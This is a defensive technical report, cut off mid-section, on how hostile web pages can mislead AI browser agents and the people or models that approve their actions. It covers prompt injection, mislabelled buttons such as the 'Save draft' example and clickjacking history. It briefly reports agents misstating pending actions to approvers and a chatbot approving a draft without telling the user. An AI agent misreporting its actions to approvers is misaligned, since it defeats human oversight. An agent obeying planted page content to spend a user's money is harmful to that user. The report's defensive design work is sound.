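# Approval requests from AI agents when the web page controls the evidence

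## What an approval request contains and who controls each part

In this report, an AI agent is a program in which a language model operates a web browser or desktop on someone's behalf. It reads pages, clicks, types and submits forms until the task is finished. Many agents stop to ask for permission before a consequential step, such as making a payment or sending an email. This message is the approval request, and the person or model that answers it is the approver. The approval evidence is what the message gives the approver to judge the step by, such as a screenshot or a sentence describing the step.

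Much of the evidence in an approval request comes from the web page the agent is about to act on. An attacker may run that page, or may only have left a comment on it. Either way, the approver may be looking at material the attacker chose, so a careful and honest approver can still allow something other than what the request described.

### The agent's loop and the pause

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for approval requests in browser agents, describes the agent's work as a loop in which it observes the page, chooses an action, carries it out and starts again. Some agents observe the page through screenshots, and the model answers with screen coordinates. Others use the DOM, the browser's internal structure of a page, which includes its elements, labels, forms and field values. Code reduces the DOM to a numbered list of buttons and fields,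 and the model picks a number. OpenAI's developer guide covers both approaches, with one set of tools for screenshots and another for page text and controls.

The model never touches the page itself. It outputs a proposed action, and ordinary application code carries it out. The developer documentation for Google's *Computer Use* breaks the cycle into four steps:

1. The application sends the user's request to the model.
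2. The model returns an action, such as a click at a given point.
3. The application executes it.
4. The application captures a new screenshot and the current address, sends both back, and the cycle resumes at step 2.

A proposed action may come with a safety decision. If that decision requires confirmation, the application must pause and ask the user before executing the action. If the user refuses, the application does not execute it.

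Google and OpenAI both advise having the agent pause late in a task. Google's sample instructions have the agent fill in the whole form and stop just before it presses "Send" or "Confirm Purchase". OpenAI's guidance is much the same, except that the agent pauses before typing sensitive data, because OpenAI counts typing into a form as transmission. A late pause gives the approver a specific recipient and amount to judge, but by then the agent has already read whatever was on the page.

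Products differ in what triggers the pause. At Google, an internal safety system can trigger it. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for planted instructions in screenshots and steer the model to ask the user when they find a likely case. OpenAI tells developers to enforce the rules in the application as well as in the model's instructions, because a model's request to act is not the user's permission.

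### How common approvals are, and who answers them

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, catalogued 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found approval at run time in 15 of them (71%). Of the mechanisms they counted, only advance limits on which files, tools and networks the agent may use were more common, at 16. They worked from public documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports, so they would have missed anything companies don't disclose. The 71% is not a rate for browser agents, because the sample mixes coding tools and enterprise platforms with computer-use agents, and many of the approvals concern typed commands rather than clicks on a web page.

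In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four of them (the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode and Codex) asked the user for permission at least some of the time. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, gave the researchers no way to allow or deny its actions, and it used Gmail freely. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), which says that ChatGPT agent pauses before sensitive steps such as completing a purchase. Both accounts may be right, since Michael and Roesner were looking for permissions that a user can set, and their example is access to mail, not a purchase.

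The approver is sometimes a model instead of a person, and is then called a model approver. Michael and Roesner observed the Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", approve the creation of an email draft by itself without telling the user. Codex has an explicit setting, off by default, that hands reviews to a model, and the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaves every approval to a model. This is hard to reconcile with the statement by Wang and colleagues that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe.

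### What the approver sees

Approval requests vary widely in how much they show. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT Actions and the default setting of the agent Manus showed the least. They asked the user whether to allow the action and gave no context. Most production prompts showed a raw command on a single line. Some products added an explanation of the risk, a preview of file changes, or an expandable summary.

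Google's sample code makes a nearly minimal request. It prints the prose explanation that came with the safety decision and asks for a yes or a no, but it does not print the address, the target of the click or the contents of the form. OpenAI recommends a fuller request that explains the action and its risk and, for sensitive data, states what the agent will share, with whom and why. A developer could meet that recommendation with a sentence the model wrote or with values that code read from the form, but the values are much better evidence of what the agent will share.

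For an agent working on a web page, the evidence can include six kinds of item. Some are page-controlled, meaning that whoever controls the page or some of the content on it can choose or change them.

| Item | How it gets into the request | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Code captures what the page has drawn | Whoever controls the page |
| Page text | Code copies it from the page | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a review, comment or advertisement there |
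| Control labels | Code reads a button's visible text, or a label intended for screen readers | Whoever controls the page; the label need not match the button's effect |
| Address | The browser supplies it | The adversary picks the name of any site they own, but not what the browser reports |
| Agent's summary | The model writes it after reading the page | The adversary, indirectly, through the text the model has read |
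| Action's parameters (verb, destination, recipient, amount, file) | Code reads them from the form about to go out, or the model states them | See below |

A hostile page can put its own recipient into a payment form, so the page controls that parameter even when trusted code reads it. The reading is still accurate, because that recipient would get the money, and an approver who sees a bad recipient has a reason to refuse. If the model merely states the parameters, nothing ensures that they are accurate.

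### What the adversary can and cannot do

Irshad and colleagues give the adversary control over everything the agent reads in the course of a legitimate task. This covers visible text, labels that a person looking at the screen would never see, and in some cases the entire page. The adversary cannot alter the user's typed instruction, the agent's code, the operating system, or the browser interface, which is the part of the window that the browser draws itself, outside the area a page can draw on. Each of these exclusions gives the designer of an approval step something to rely on:

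- If the instruction is intact, there is a fixed record of what the user wanted, against which to compare the pending action.
- If the code that inspects the page and performs the clicks is intact, it can read the action's parameters straight from the form.
- If the browser interface is intact, there is a place to display those parameters that the page cannot cover or restyle.
- If the approver's device is intact, a click on "Approve" really came from the approver.

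This list deliberately omits the model. Irshad and colleagues treat it as potentially compromised and do not assume that anything it writes is faithful, including its summary of what it is about to do. The model has already processed the adversary's text, so an approval request that rests on its summary relies on a part of the system that the page can influence.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) assumes a stronger adversary, one who controls the agent's whole computer, its memory, its stored credentials and every chat channel it can write to. Only a separate gateway machine and the user's phone remain trusted. Under these assumptions, a dialog drawn by the browser on the agent's own machine is unsafe, although Irshad and colleagues' assumptions would make it safe. Which assumptions to adopt depends on whether the builder expects a web page to mislead the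 model or fears that an attacker could take over the agent's machine.

"The user's instruction" also doesn't include everything the user gives the agent. OpenAI advises developers to treat what the user typed as valid intent, but to treat pasted text, uploaded documents and emails as third-party material, which cannot grant permission by itself. For example, a user who pastes in a supplier's message has not endorsed the requests in it.

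The assumptions are even harder to justify when the approver is a model. Wang and colleagues call this arrangement circular because an attacker who can mislead the agent with planted text may be able to mislead the model that checks it in the same way. An intact device guarantees where the answer came from, but it doesn't protect the judgement of a model that has just read the adversary's page text as part of the request.

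Some failures fall outside this threat model. A con artist may persuade the user to name the wrong account in the instruction itself. An approver may allow a harmful action even when the request describes it truthfully. An agent can also leak information just by visiting an address, which doesn't trigger an approval request in the design of Irshad and colleagues because no form is submitted.

### How a page turns the agent's authority against the user

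The best-known route is indirect prompt injection, in which someone tries to redirect an agent by planting instructions in content it reads. In OpenAI's example, an agent researching a holiday finds harmful instructions in a comment on a listing or in a review. Michael and Roesner describe the underlying problem as agents unavoidably conflating instructions and data. The user's request and the reviewer's comment both reach the model as text.

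The planted text does not have to look like a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the pretexts fraudsters use on people. One email, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, posed as a routine follow-up on office business and worked half the time in testing with a particular user prompt. OpenAI concludes that filtering inputs is not enough and that the system should also limit what a misled agent can do. For example, if an agent has been persuaded to send information from a conversation to a third party, ChatGPT either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for approval.

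Security researchers have long called this kind of situation a confused deputy problem. One party tricks a program into using authority that the party itself lacks. The browser agent fits this description closely because it acts with the user's logged-in sessions and saved passwords. It can therefore spend the user's money, which a stranger's web page can't do by itself.

The trick does not require the agent to obey instructions from the page. On one test page that Irshad and colleagues built, the user asks the agent to submit a contact form. When the agent submits it, the form sends the message to an outside address that the user never mentioned. The page contains no injected instructions, so training models to resist injection, though worthwhile, would not prevent this.

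### The "Save draft" button

Irshad and colleagues give another example, in which the problem affects the approval request itself. A user asks an agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page shows one button, labelled "Save draft", but pressing it would send 5,000 to a recipient the user never named.

If the application builds its request from the label, the approver reads that the assistant wants to "Save draft" and must approve or cancel. The request matches the instruction almost word for word, so a conscientious approver allows it and the payment goes through. Web pages used the same mismatch between label and effect to trick human visitors long before agents existed, most famously in clickjacking. The problem also occurs outside test pages, since Kodathala and colleagues cite practitioner reports of deployed agents that misstated pending actions to their approvers.

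Irshad and colleagues reduce the problem to two formulas. Write *a* for the pending action and θ(*a*) for its true parameters: the verb, the destination, the recipient and the amount. Write ℓ for the label on the page, *m* for text the model has generated, *I* for the user's instruction, and σ for the description that the approver sees. The unsafe kind of request computes

σ = f(ℓ, *m*)

and the kind they propose computes

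σ = g(θ(*a*), *I*).

The approver allows the action if σ looks consistent with *I*. To succeed, the adversary needs a harmful θ(*a*) and a harmless σ. Both are possible under f because it computes σ without using θ(*a*). In the example, ℓ is "Save draft", *m* is what the model wrote after reading that label, and the description doesn't include the transfer of 5,000.

Under g, the adversary cannot make the description harmless without making the action harmless too. The request would show the transfer, its recipient and the amount. Because *I* is also an input, the request could also show that neither the recipient nor the amount came from the user, which matters if the approver would not recognise a wrong account number.

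Irshad and colleagues overgeneralize when they present the formula f as a description of current confirmations. Coding agents commonly display the raw command, and OpenAI's check on outgoing data shows the data. The formula does fit requests like the one in Google's sample code, where the approver gets a prose explanation but nothing that code has read from the form.

Using g is also not enough by itself to protect anyone. The application has to display σ somewhere the adversary cannot alter it, or the page can misstate the result. θ(*a*) also has to stay unchanged until the action is carried out. A page can rewrite a form after the approver has said yes, and the description they read is then no longer true when the money moves.

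## How web pages have misled people: clickjacking and imitation interfaces

Security researchers call the trick behind the "Save draft" button UI redress. An attacker disguises what an interface does, so that a person's click has an effect they did not intend. In clickjacking, the best-known form, the person typically sees a harmless button, but an invisible button from another website lies on top of it and receives the click. Many of the published attacks targeted permission prompts for webcams, email accounts or software installation, so they closely resemble misleading approval requests.

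### The 2002 report and the 2008 disclosures

Most clickjacking relies on frames. A frame is a region of a web page that shows a page from somewhere else, such as a video on a news site. The framed page works as usual, so if the visitor is logged in to the site it came from, a click inside the frame can act on their account.

In June 2002 Jesse Ruderman complained to the developers of the Mozilla browser that frames were transparent by default. He warned in his bug report, *iframe content background defaults to transparent* (2002), that a site could show a page like Yahoo's in a frame and add its own items to it. The developer who handled the report replied that transparency added no new danger because pages could already place things in front of a frame, and that an attacker could always copy another site's logo and layout anyway. Ruderman answered that a copy is not equivalent, because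 a click inside a genuine Amazon frame involves the visitor's Amazon login and can cost them money.

The developer partly agreed, and imagined someone covering up an eBay item's description to get a higher bid. The two discussed greying out partly covered frames and preventing sites from framing other sites' secure pages. But many sites had menus that dropped down over framed advertisements, and the developer did not want to spoil them. Mozilla closed the report without a fix.

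One of the developer's arguments looks backwards now, because the attacks that later became common put a decoy button under an invisible frame. The decoy doesn't need to receive the click, since the frame is the real target. The developer had argued that things over a frame were much more dangerous than things under it, because whatever is underneath never receives a click.

Two web security researchers, Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman, coined the name "clickjacking" in 2008. They withdrew a conference talk on their work that September. According to Dark Reading's *Disclosure of Major New Web 'Clickjacking' Threat Gets Deferred* (2008), Adobe had asked for time to patch one of its products. Grossman was surprised that Adobe accepted responsibility, since he and Hansen blamed the browsers. A few weeks later, in CGISecurity's interview *Jeremiah Grossman provides more details on clickjacking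 attack* (2008), he said that he and Hansen had recently learned that browser makers had known about the technique since 2002.

The Adobe product was Flash Player, a plug-in for games and video that could also give websites access to a webcam. On 7 October 2008, Aharonovsky published *Malicious camera spying using clickjacking*, which demonstrated how someone playing a short web game could unknowingly grant a site access to their camera and microphone. Adobe quickly added code to its settings pages to keep them out of other sites' frames, and Aharonovsky estimated that this protected 99.9% of users from his particular exploit.

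The fix worked until 2011. As Ullrich explains in *New Flash Click Jacking Exploit*, the protective code was in the settings page, so a hostile site could bypass it by framing only the settings control. Adobe fixed the problem again, this time by changing files on its own servers, so users didn't have to install anything.

### The target, the pointer and the moment

*Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) is the most useful analysis of these attacks. It argues that the sensitive button usually works as its makers intended, but the attacker presents it out of context. It also sets out three conditions under which a click reflects what the user meant.

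One condition is that the user must be able to see and recognise the whole of the element they are about to click. "Likejacking" violated this condition on a large scale. Visitors clicked a button to claim a free iPad, and an invisible Facebook "Like" button on top of it received the click. The attacker's site then appeared in their friends' news feeds as something they liked. An attacker can also cover only part of the element. Huang and colleagues describe a PayPal payment dialog in which the attacker covers the recipient and the amount but leaves the "Pay" button in view, so the user knows that they are paying but not whom or how much.

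The cursor on the screen must also show where a click will land. Huang and colleagues built a page that played a loud video advertisement with a "skip this ad" link. The page hid the real cursor and drew a false one some distance away. When the user moved the false cursor to the link and clicked, the click landed on the "Allow" button of Flash Player's webcam dialog. Nothing covered the dialog, but the user was looking elsewhere.

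Finally, the user needs enough time to take in what is under the pointer. People take a few hundred milliseconds to react to a visual change, and an attacker can act before they do. In another test by Huang and colleagues, the page prompted users to double-click. Between the two clicks, a Google window for granting a site access to the user's account appeared under the pointer, and the second click landed on "Allow". Huang and colleagues compare this to a familiar kind of software bug, in which a program checks something and then uses it after it has changed, though here the person does the checking.

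Huang and colleagues exclude ordinary persuasion from their definition of clickjacking. If a site surrounds a fully visible "Like" button with pictures from a charity, a visitor may misunderstand what they are endorsing, but they see the button and mean to press it. A browser can't prevent that misunderstanding by protecting the button.

### How many people the attacks fooled

Huang and colleagues tested simulated versions of the attacks on people in February 2012. They recruited 3,521 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and offered 25 cents for about a minute's work. They assigned each participant at random to one of 27 groups, which differed in the attack and in the defence, if any. The task ran on a domain with no visible link to the researchers' institution, so that participants would treat it like any unfamiliar site. The final count was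 2,064 people, after the researchers dropped repeat participants and, in the tests that used Facebook's button, anyone they could not confirm was logged in to Facebook.

With the false cursor, 31 of 72 participants (43%) pressed the button that would have granted webcam access. In a control group with a normal cursor and a working "skip" link, 4 of 68 did. The trick probably works better than the 43% suggests, because only about half of the control group tried to skip the advertisement. If the same share tried in the attack group, the false cursor fooled about 84% of those who tried.

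The double-click attack succeeded against 43 of 90 people. Many of the rest escaped by luck, because the Google window took more than half a second to load for 31 of the 46 who did not click in time.

In the third experiment, participants played a game in which they raced to click buttons around the screen for a $100 prize. At some point a Facebook "Like" button replaced a game button, under a false cursor, and 83 of 84 players clicked it, which is the source of the 98% success rate in the paper's abstract. But in a comparison group the "Like" button appeared in plain view as the next thing to click, and 83 of 84 players clicked it too. With the webcam "Allow" button in plain view, 69 of 71 clicked. The deception therefore added nothing measurable to the total, because the game had accustomed people to clicking whatever came up.

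Huang and colleagues tried to distinguish people who were deceived from those who were willing to click by counting how many clicked the first time their pointer entered the button. Without a defence, 78 of 84 people did. With several defences combined, 3 of 73 did, but 45 of those 73 still clicked eventually, after they'd had time to look at the button. This last figure is relevant to anyone who plans to send an approver dozens of requests in a row.

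Participants' accounts were not much help. Some denied clicking the button, although the logs showed them hovering over it for several seconds and then pressing it. A test of an approval step should record what approvers do as well as ask what they noticed.

### Imitating the browser itself

A page can also mislead visitors by imitating something they trust, without involving a real button. It can draw a copy of the browser interface in the area it controls, although it cannot draw on the real interface. Researchers call a fake browser window inside a page a picture-in-picture attack.

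*An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) tested how well such windows work. Twenty-seven people got to know the real sites of PayPal and a bank, then classified 12 websites as genuine or fraudulent. Each fake window had an address bar and a padlock that showed false certificate details when clicked, and the user could drag the window around inside the page. Participants accepted these windows as legitimate 63% of the time. Two of the three fake windows had a colour scheme that did not match the rest of the computer, but this made no difference. Most participants found it hard to see the mismatch even when the researchers pointed it out afterwards.

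Only three people rejected all three fakes. Two of them became suspicious when they tried a browser feature, such as right-clicking, and it did not work. The third refused to trust any pop-up window.

Hallam-Baker (2007), who worked at the certificate company VeriSign, doubted that the threat was plausible. He wrote on a web standards mailing list that he did not see how he would fool himself into believing in a browser inside a browser that an email had launched. He may well be right about himself. The participants were not security specialists, but they knew that some of the sites were fakes and were looking for them, which most people are not doing when they pay a bill.

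The same idea now appears in fake login windows. Many sites let visitors sign in with a Google or Microsoft account through a small pop-up, so attackers copy this familiar window. In 2022 a researcher who writes as mr.d0x named this version "browser-in-the-browser". The page draws the pop-up, including an address bar that shows the genuine login address. Jackson and colleagues had already described a check that still works. The user tries to drag the window outside the page, which is possible only if the window is real. An approver who receives only a screenshot cannot do this.

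Attackers can also exploit tabs, because people forget how they opened them. In 2010 the designer Aza Raskin described "tabnabbing", in which a harmless-looking page in a neglected tab turns into a copy of a login page. When the visitor comes back, they assume they left the login page open. The browser extension NoScript blocks this, but most browsers do not, because some pages have good reasons to change in the background.

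### What the studies of security indicators found

Browsers have long shown small signs of whether a site can be trusted, but studies of these signs are discouraging. *Why Phishing Works* (Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, 2006) describes two of them. In one, Friedman and colleagues interviewed 72 people, who could not reliably tell from screenshots of a browser whether the connection was secure. In the other, by Wu and colleagues, fake sites tricked people even when a toolbar had notified them of a security concern.

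Jackson and colleagues were mainly interested in the green address bar, then new, that Internet Explorer 7 showed when a certificate company had verified the legal business behind a site. This scheme was called extended validation. One group saw the green bar at the real sites and read the browser's help file about it, one group saw it without an explanation, and a control group never saw it. The green bar did not help either group spot the fakes, and nobody in the group without an explanation reported using it.

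Participants who had read the help file were more likely than the control group to trust both the fake windows and a genuine but odd-looking PayPal page. They had read that the browser warns about suspicious pages, and several concluded that a page without a warning must be safe. The differences between groups are uncertain because the study had 27 participants in three groups, but the mechanism is plausible. If an approval step flags some requests as risky, users could similarly assume that the others are safe. Chrome and Firefox stopped displaying the verified company name in the address bar in 2019.

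Explicit warnings worked better. Some of the fake sites in the study had addresses that closely resembled the real ones, such as one that spelled "west" with two v's. Participants accepted these sites 48% of the time without a warning and 11% when the browser displayed a yellow "suspicious page" notice. Nobody accepted a site the browser had blocked outright. Because participants knew their job was to find fakes, Jackson and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on how well such signs work.

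The typeface affected how many people a fake address fooled. In the study by Dhamija and colleagues, the address with two v's in place of a w fooled 91% of participants on a computer whose address bar left no gap between the v's. Internet Explorer on Windows left a gap, and fewer people were fooled. One participant instead checked the certificate details, where the letters did touch, and accepted the fake.

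### Keeping pages out of frames

Websites first defended themselves against clickjacking with "frame busting", a short script that checks whether the page is inside a frame and, if so, usually takes over the whole window. In *Busting Frame Busting* (2010), Rydstedt, Bursztein and colleagues found such scripts on 14% of the 500 most popular websites and 60% of the top ten, and could get around every one.

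The script's basic weakness was that it ran inside a frame on the attacker's page. Browsers gave the outer page various ways to switch off scripts in a frame, or to cancel the framed page's attempt to take over the window. One way to cancel the attempt used a dialog that asked the user to confirm that they wanted to leave. The browser drew the dialog, but the outer page could write part of the question. Someone who thought they were on PayPal and saw "Do you want to exit PayPal?" would probably say no, which kept PayPal inside the attacker's frame. The major browsers have since replaced the page's words with fixed text.

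Other failures came from careless exceptions. U.S. Bank's script allowed framing by any site whose domain contained "usbank", so it would have allowed a Norwegian state bank at husbanken.no and the Bank of Moscow at rusbank.org. Nearly every site that protected its main pages had left its mobile version unprotected, although the two often shared the same login.

A sturdier approach is to have the browser enforce the rule. With X-Frame-Options, which Microsoft introduced in Internet Explorer 8 in 2009, a site sends an instruction with the page, and the browser refuses to frame the page. Its successor, frame-ancestors, lets the site list who may frame the page. Adoption was slow. Rydstedt and colleagues found X-Frame-Options on only three of the 500 sites. Two years later, Lekies and colleagues (2012) reported in *On the Fragility and Limitations of Current Browser-Provided Clickjacking Protection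 Schemes* that about 15% of the sites they analysed had some protection against clickjacking.

These rules cannot protect a button whose purpose is to appear on other people's sites. Facebook would have to permit much of the web to frame its "Like" button. The rules also have no effect on a page that opens in its own window, such as the Google dialog in the double-click experiment. Google had protected that dialog with X-Frame-Options, but the attack still worked.

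### Checking visibility and slowing the click

When a button must work inside a frame, the browser can check whether the user can see it. Huang and colleagues proposed a defence in which a site marks its sensitive elements. When someone clicks one, the browser compares a screenshot of that part of the screen with an image of the element drawn on its own, and discards the click if the two differ. The prototype added a delay of about 30 milliseconds at worst. NoScript had offered a similar check since 2008, but it checked all frames from other sites, so false alarms interrupted users with prompts.

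Chrome has included a related feature, Intersection Observer v2, since April 2019, and other browsers built on the same code, such as Microsoft Edge, also have it. A framed page can use it to check whether something is covering one of its elements, but the site's developers have to add that check and decide how the page responds to the result.

Users can misunderstand an interface even when it is fully visible, as the false cursor showed. *Clickjacking Revisited* (2014) treats clickjacking as an attack on human perception. It presents five attacks, with success rates from 20% to 99%, that got past visibility protections then under discussion as a web standard. The attacks targeted that proposal rather than the later Chrome feature, but any defence that checks only what is on the screen has the same limitation.

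Security dialogs need a delay to guard against timing attacks. Ruderman's *Race conditions in security dialogs* (2004) showed that a dialog could appear so suddenly that users would answer it with a keystroke or click meant for something else. Mozilla's browsers, Internet Explorer and Opera were all vulnerable, and an attacker could use this to install hostile software. Firefox responded by keeping the "Install" button inactive for three seconds.

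Ruderman complained that some users then set the delay to zero because they thought its purpose was to make them read the dialog. One of them replied in the comments that a countdown looks like an attempt to annoy people into paying for a product, and that one line of explanation would have helped. Ruderman also said that advanced users were the most at risk, because they type and double-click faster than they react to surprises.

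Ruderman thought a shorter delay might be safe but that it would be hard to test. The 2012 experiments partly answered this. A quarter-second delay cut the number of victims of the double-click attack to 2 of 91. The attack fooled none of 88 people when clicks were ignored until the user had moved the pointer out of the dialog and back in. In the game, an attacker could allow for a delay by making the switch early, so it worked better to start the delay when the pointer entered the button.

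### Attacks since 2024

Both the double-click trick and the invisible prompt have reappeared in newer settings. In December 2024 the researcher Paulos Yibelo published a version of the double-click attack called "DoubleClickjacking". It targeted permission dialogs on well-known sites that had framing protection, which did not help because the attack used no frames. It worked on the same principle that Huang and colleagues had demonstrated twelve years earlier.

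In August 2025 Marek Tóth reported clickjacking flaws in the browser extensions of 11 password managers. These extensions offer to fill in logins or card numbers, often through a prompt drawn inside the web page. A hostile page could make the prompt invisible and get the user to click it. Several vendors, but not all, had released fixes by the time Tóth published. An agent's approval dialog would have the same weakness if the browser drew it inside the page, where the page could alter it.

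Phones have a version of clickjacking called tapjacking. The usual defences look for overlays, where one app draws on top of another. *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Android that gets around these defences because it uses no overlay. An app can open another app with an animation, such as a slow fade-in. During the fade, the new app is already in front and receives taps, although the user can hardly see it. In a demonstration that TU Wien Informatics describes, the user taps bugs in a game but is actually operating a browser. A malicious app needs no permissions to do this, and it can use the attack to gain access to sensitive data or even wipe the phone.

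Beer and colleagues examined 99,705 apps from Google's Play Store and judged 76.3% of them vulnerable, but found none exploiting the technique. All 20 participants in a study missed at least one variant of the attack. The attack worked on Android 15. Websites were also at risk, since Android apps can open web pages with the same kind of animation. Beer and colleagues list Firefox versions before 136 as affected.

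### The same failures in approval requests

When an agent acts on the page, the approver's click on "Approve" can be sound even though the request fails one of the conditions. The last row of the table covers imitation, which is not one of Huang and colleagues' conditions.

| Condition | How web pages broke it | Matching failure in an approval request |
|---|---|---|
| Target: the person sees all of what they are about to activate | An invisible "Like" button, or a payment dialog with the amount covered | The request shows the button's label but leaves out the recipient and the amount |
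| Pointer: the click lands where the person thinks it will | A false cursor | The request highlights one button in the screenshot, but the agent clicks another |
| Moment: the person has had time to take in what is there now | A permission dialog that appears between two clicks | The page changes after the approver has looked, or a new request appears just as they answer the last one |
| Interface: a window is what it appears to be | A fake browser or login window inside a page | The screenshot contains an address bar that the page drew, or the page imitates the approval dialog |

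## What screenshots, page text and labels can and cannot establish

An approval request can mislead even when every item in it is genuine. The "Save draft" button did carry that label, so a screenshot of it would have been authentic. The table shows what an approver can conclude from each common type of evidence.

| Item | Who produces it | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
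| Screenshot | The page draws the content and the agent's software captures it | How one visible area looked at one moment | Where a form sends its data, hidden values, anything outside the visible area, later changes |
| Visible page text | The site's owner, or anyone who can post there | The page contained these words when code read them | Who wrote the words and whether they are true |
| Accessibility label | The site's developers | How the page describes a control to a screen reader | What the control does, and whether the label matches the text on the screen |
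| Page address, as reported by the browser | The browser | Which site served the page | Whether the user meant to deal with that site, and where its forms send data |
| Link or form destination | The page sets it and trusted code reads it | Where the browser would send the request if the agent acted now | What the receiving site will do, and whether the page changes the destination first |
| Agent's summary | The model | What the model wrote after reading the page | Whether the model understood the page, and whether the action matches the summary |

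### Screenshots

A screenshot is good evidence of how a page looks but weak evidence of what an action on it will do. According to Irshad and colleagues, the effect of a web action depends on the form's destination, the final values of its fields and the target of a link. A page does not have to display any of these. For example, a form can include hidden fields, and the browser sends their values along with those of the visible fields. A screenshot also omits whatever is further down the page, and it is out of date as soon as the page changes.

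Even in software that isn't designed to deceive, appearance can be a poor guide to function. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of models for operating computers, gives the example of two similar-looking alignment icons in the drawing program Inkscape. One moves whole objects, while the other aligns the text inside a text box. In another example, a tester edits the title of a record and saves it. The new title appears on the screen, so a screenshot taken then would suggest that the save had worked, but the old title returns when the tester reloads the page because the site never stored the change.

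That tester could at least reload the page, but an approver has to decide before the agent presses the button, when there is no result to inspect.

### Why a click needs its picture

An agent that works from screenshots may issue a command to click 450 pixels across and 320 pixels down. The command doesn't identify the button or what clicking it will do. That point could be "Cancel" or "Delete account", depending on what is on the screen when the click arrives, so an approver who sees only the coordinates can't assess the command. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual Confused Deputy* that ordinary access rules, which allow or forbid named operations, can't assess such a command without the screenshot either.

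Liu and colleagues adapt the older idea of a confused deputy to this situation. The model looks at a screenshot and chooses a point, intending to click one element. On the real screen, a different element occupies that point. They call this event a visual confused deputy, and give three causes:

- The model misjudges where the element is, or mistakes another element for it.
- A compromised part of the agent's software alters the screenshot before the model receives it.
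- The screen changes between the screenshot and the click.

Under Irshad and colleagues' assumptions, a web page cannot alter a screenshot on its way to the model, but the page can change its own content before the click lands, as happens in double-click attacks on people.

An altered screenshot also makes the record misleading. If the log keeps only the image that the model received, the click will look correct to anyone who reviews it later. A reviewer could discover the mismatch only with a separate capture of the real display.

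### A check outside the agent

Liu and colleagues consider it circular to have a model check its own clicks, because a model that misread the screen once may misread it again. They built a separate check that examines each click before it happens. The check crops a 100-by-100-pixel square around the click point and compares it with reference pictures of risky and safe buttons. It also compares the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of risky and safe actions. Each comparison goes by the closest match, and in the basic design either one can block the click.

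The study's largest test used 260 screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of how well models locate controls in professional software. Each screenshot had one simulated correct click and three wrong ones, for a total of 1,040 clicks. The image check blocked 83.1% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones, which gave an F1 score of 0.889.

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of blocked clicks that really were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong clicks that the check blocked. The formula is

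F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the result lies between 0 and 1. When Liu and colleagues let the text check add blocks of its own, F1 rose to 0.915. The combination caught 34 more wrong clicks without blocking any more correct ones.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because three quarters of the test clicks were wrong. A check that blocked every click would have had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.75, for an F1 of 0.857. In ordinary use most clicks are right, so false alarms make up a larger share of the blocks. If 5% of clicks were wrong, and the combined check made errors at the same rates as in the test, about seven in ten of its blocks would be false alarms. Someone assessing such a check should ask what share of wrong clicks it misses and what share of correct clicks it blocks, since neither rate depends on how common wrong clicks are.

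The image check cannot tell harmful clicks from harmless ones when the button looks the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues tried 20 cases with plain grey buttons such as "Send", "Confirm" and "Submit". Half were harmful, and the image check caught none of them, for an F1 of 0. The text check classified all 20 correctly. However, the reasoning in the harmful cases described the harm, such as sending stolen keys to an outside server. An agent misled by a page has no reason to write that. In the "Save draft" case, it would write about saving a draft, and the text check would probably allow the click.

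Liu and colleagues also recreated 13 scenarios from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for computer-use agents. The check blocked all seven harmful actions, but the researchers acknowledge that only one involved a real mismatch between intention and target, in which the agent was about to click "Install Now" instead of "Cancel". The check caught the other six because the buttons looked dangerous. It also blocked two of the six harmless actions, a legitimate email and a deletion that the user had requested. The researchers regard such errors as unavoidable for a check that judges one button at a time.

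Liu and colleagues list other substantial limits. The check doesn't read the email or form that a click would send, and it cannot detect harm that builds up over several harmless-looking clicks. They did not model an attacker who tries to fool the classifier. Each builder has to collect suitable examples for their own software. For ambiguous buttons, they suggest considering the whole screen or asking a person, but that person will also need evidence to make the decision.

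### How often current models miss

Liu and colleagues expected models to keep missing their targets for the foreseeable future. They cited a study in which 56.7% of actions missed, and a best single-model score of 43.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro. But in its September 2026 *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reported a score of 92.7% for that model, compared with 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest NorthCUA model scored 93.3%.

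The *NorthCUA Technical Report* also includes a separate run of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 80.0%, almost 13 points below OpenAI's reported score. Different settings may explain the gap, since OpenAI reports the best result at any level of reasoning effort. Builders should therefore measure the model inside their own agent instead of relying on a published score.

Models still have trouble when the control they are asked to find is missing. Another benchmark, OSWorld-G, includes 54 requests for something that isn't on the screen, and the largest NorthCUA model correctly declined 75.9% of them. This could matter when a page lacks the safe option an agent is looking for. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) found that accuracy can also fall sharply in particular regions of the screen, even when the target is easy to see.

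If an approval request includes a screenshot for this kind of click, trusted code should mark the exact click point on it, because a sentence naming the button only repeats the model's identification of the target.

### Page text and accessibility labels

An agent that uses the DOM avoids misplaced clicks, but it relies more heavily on the words attached to each element.

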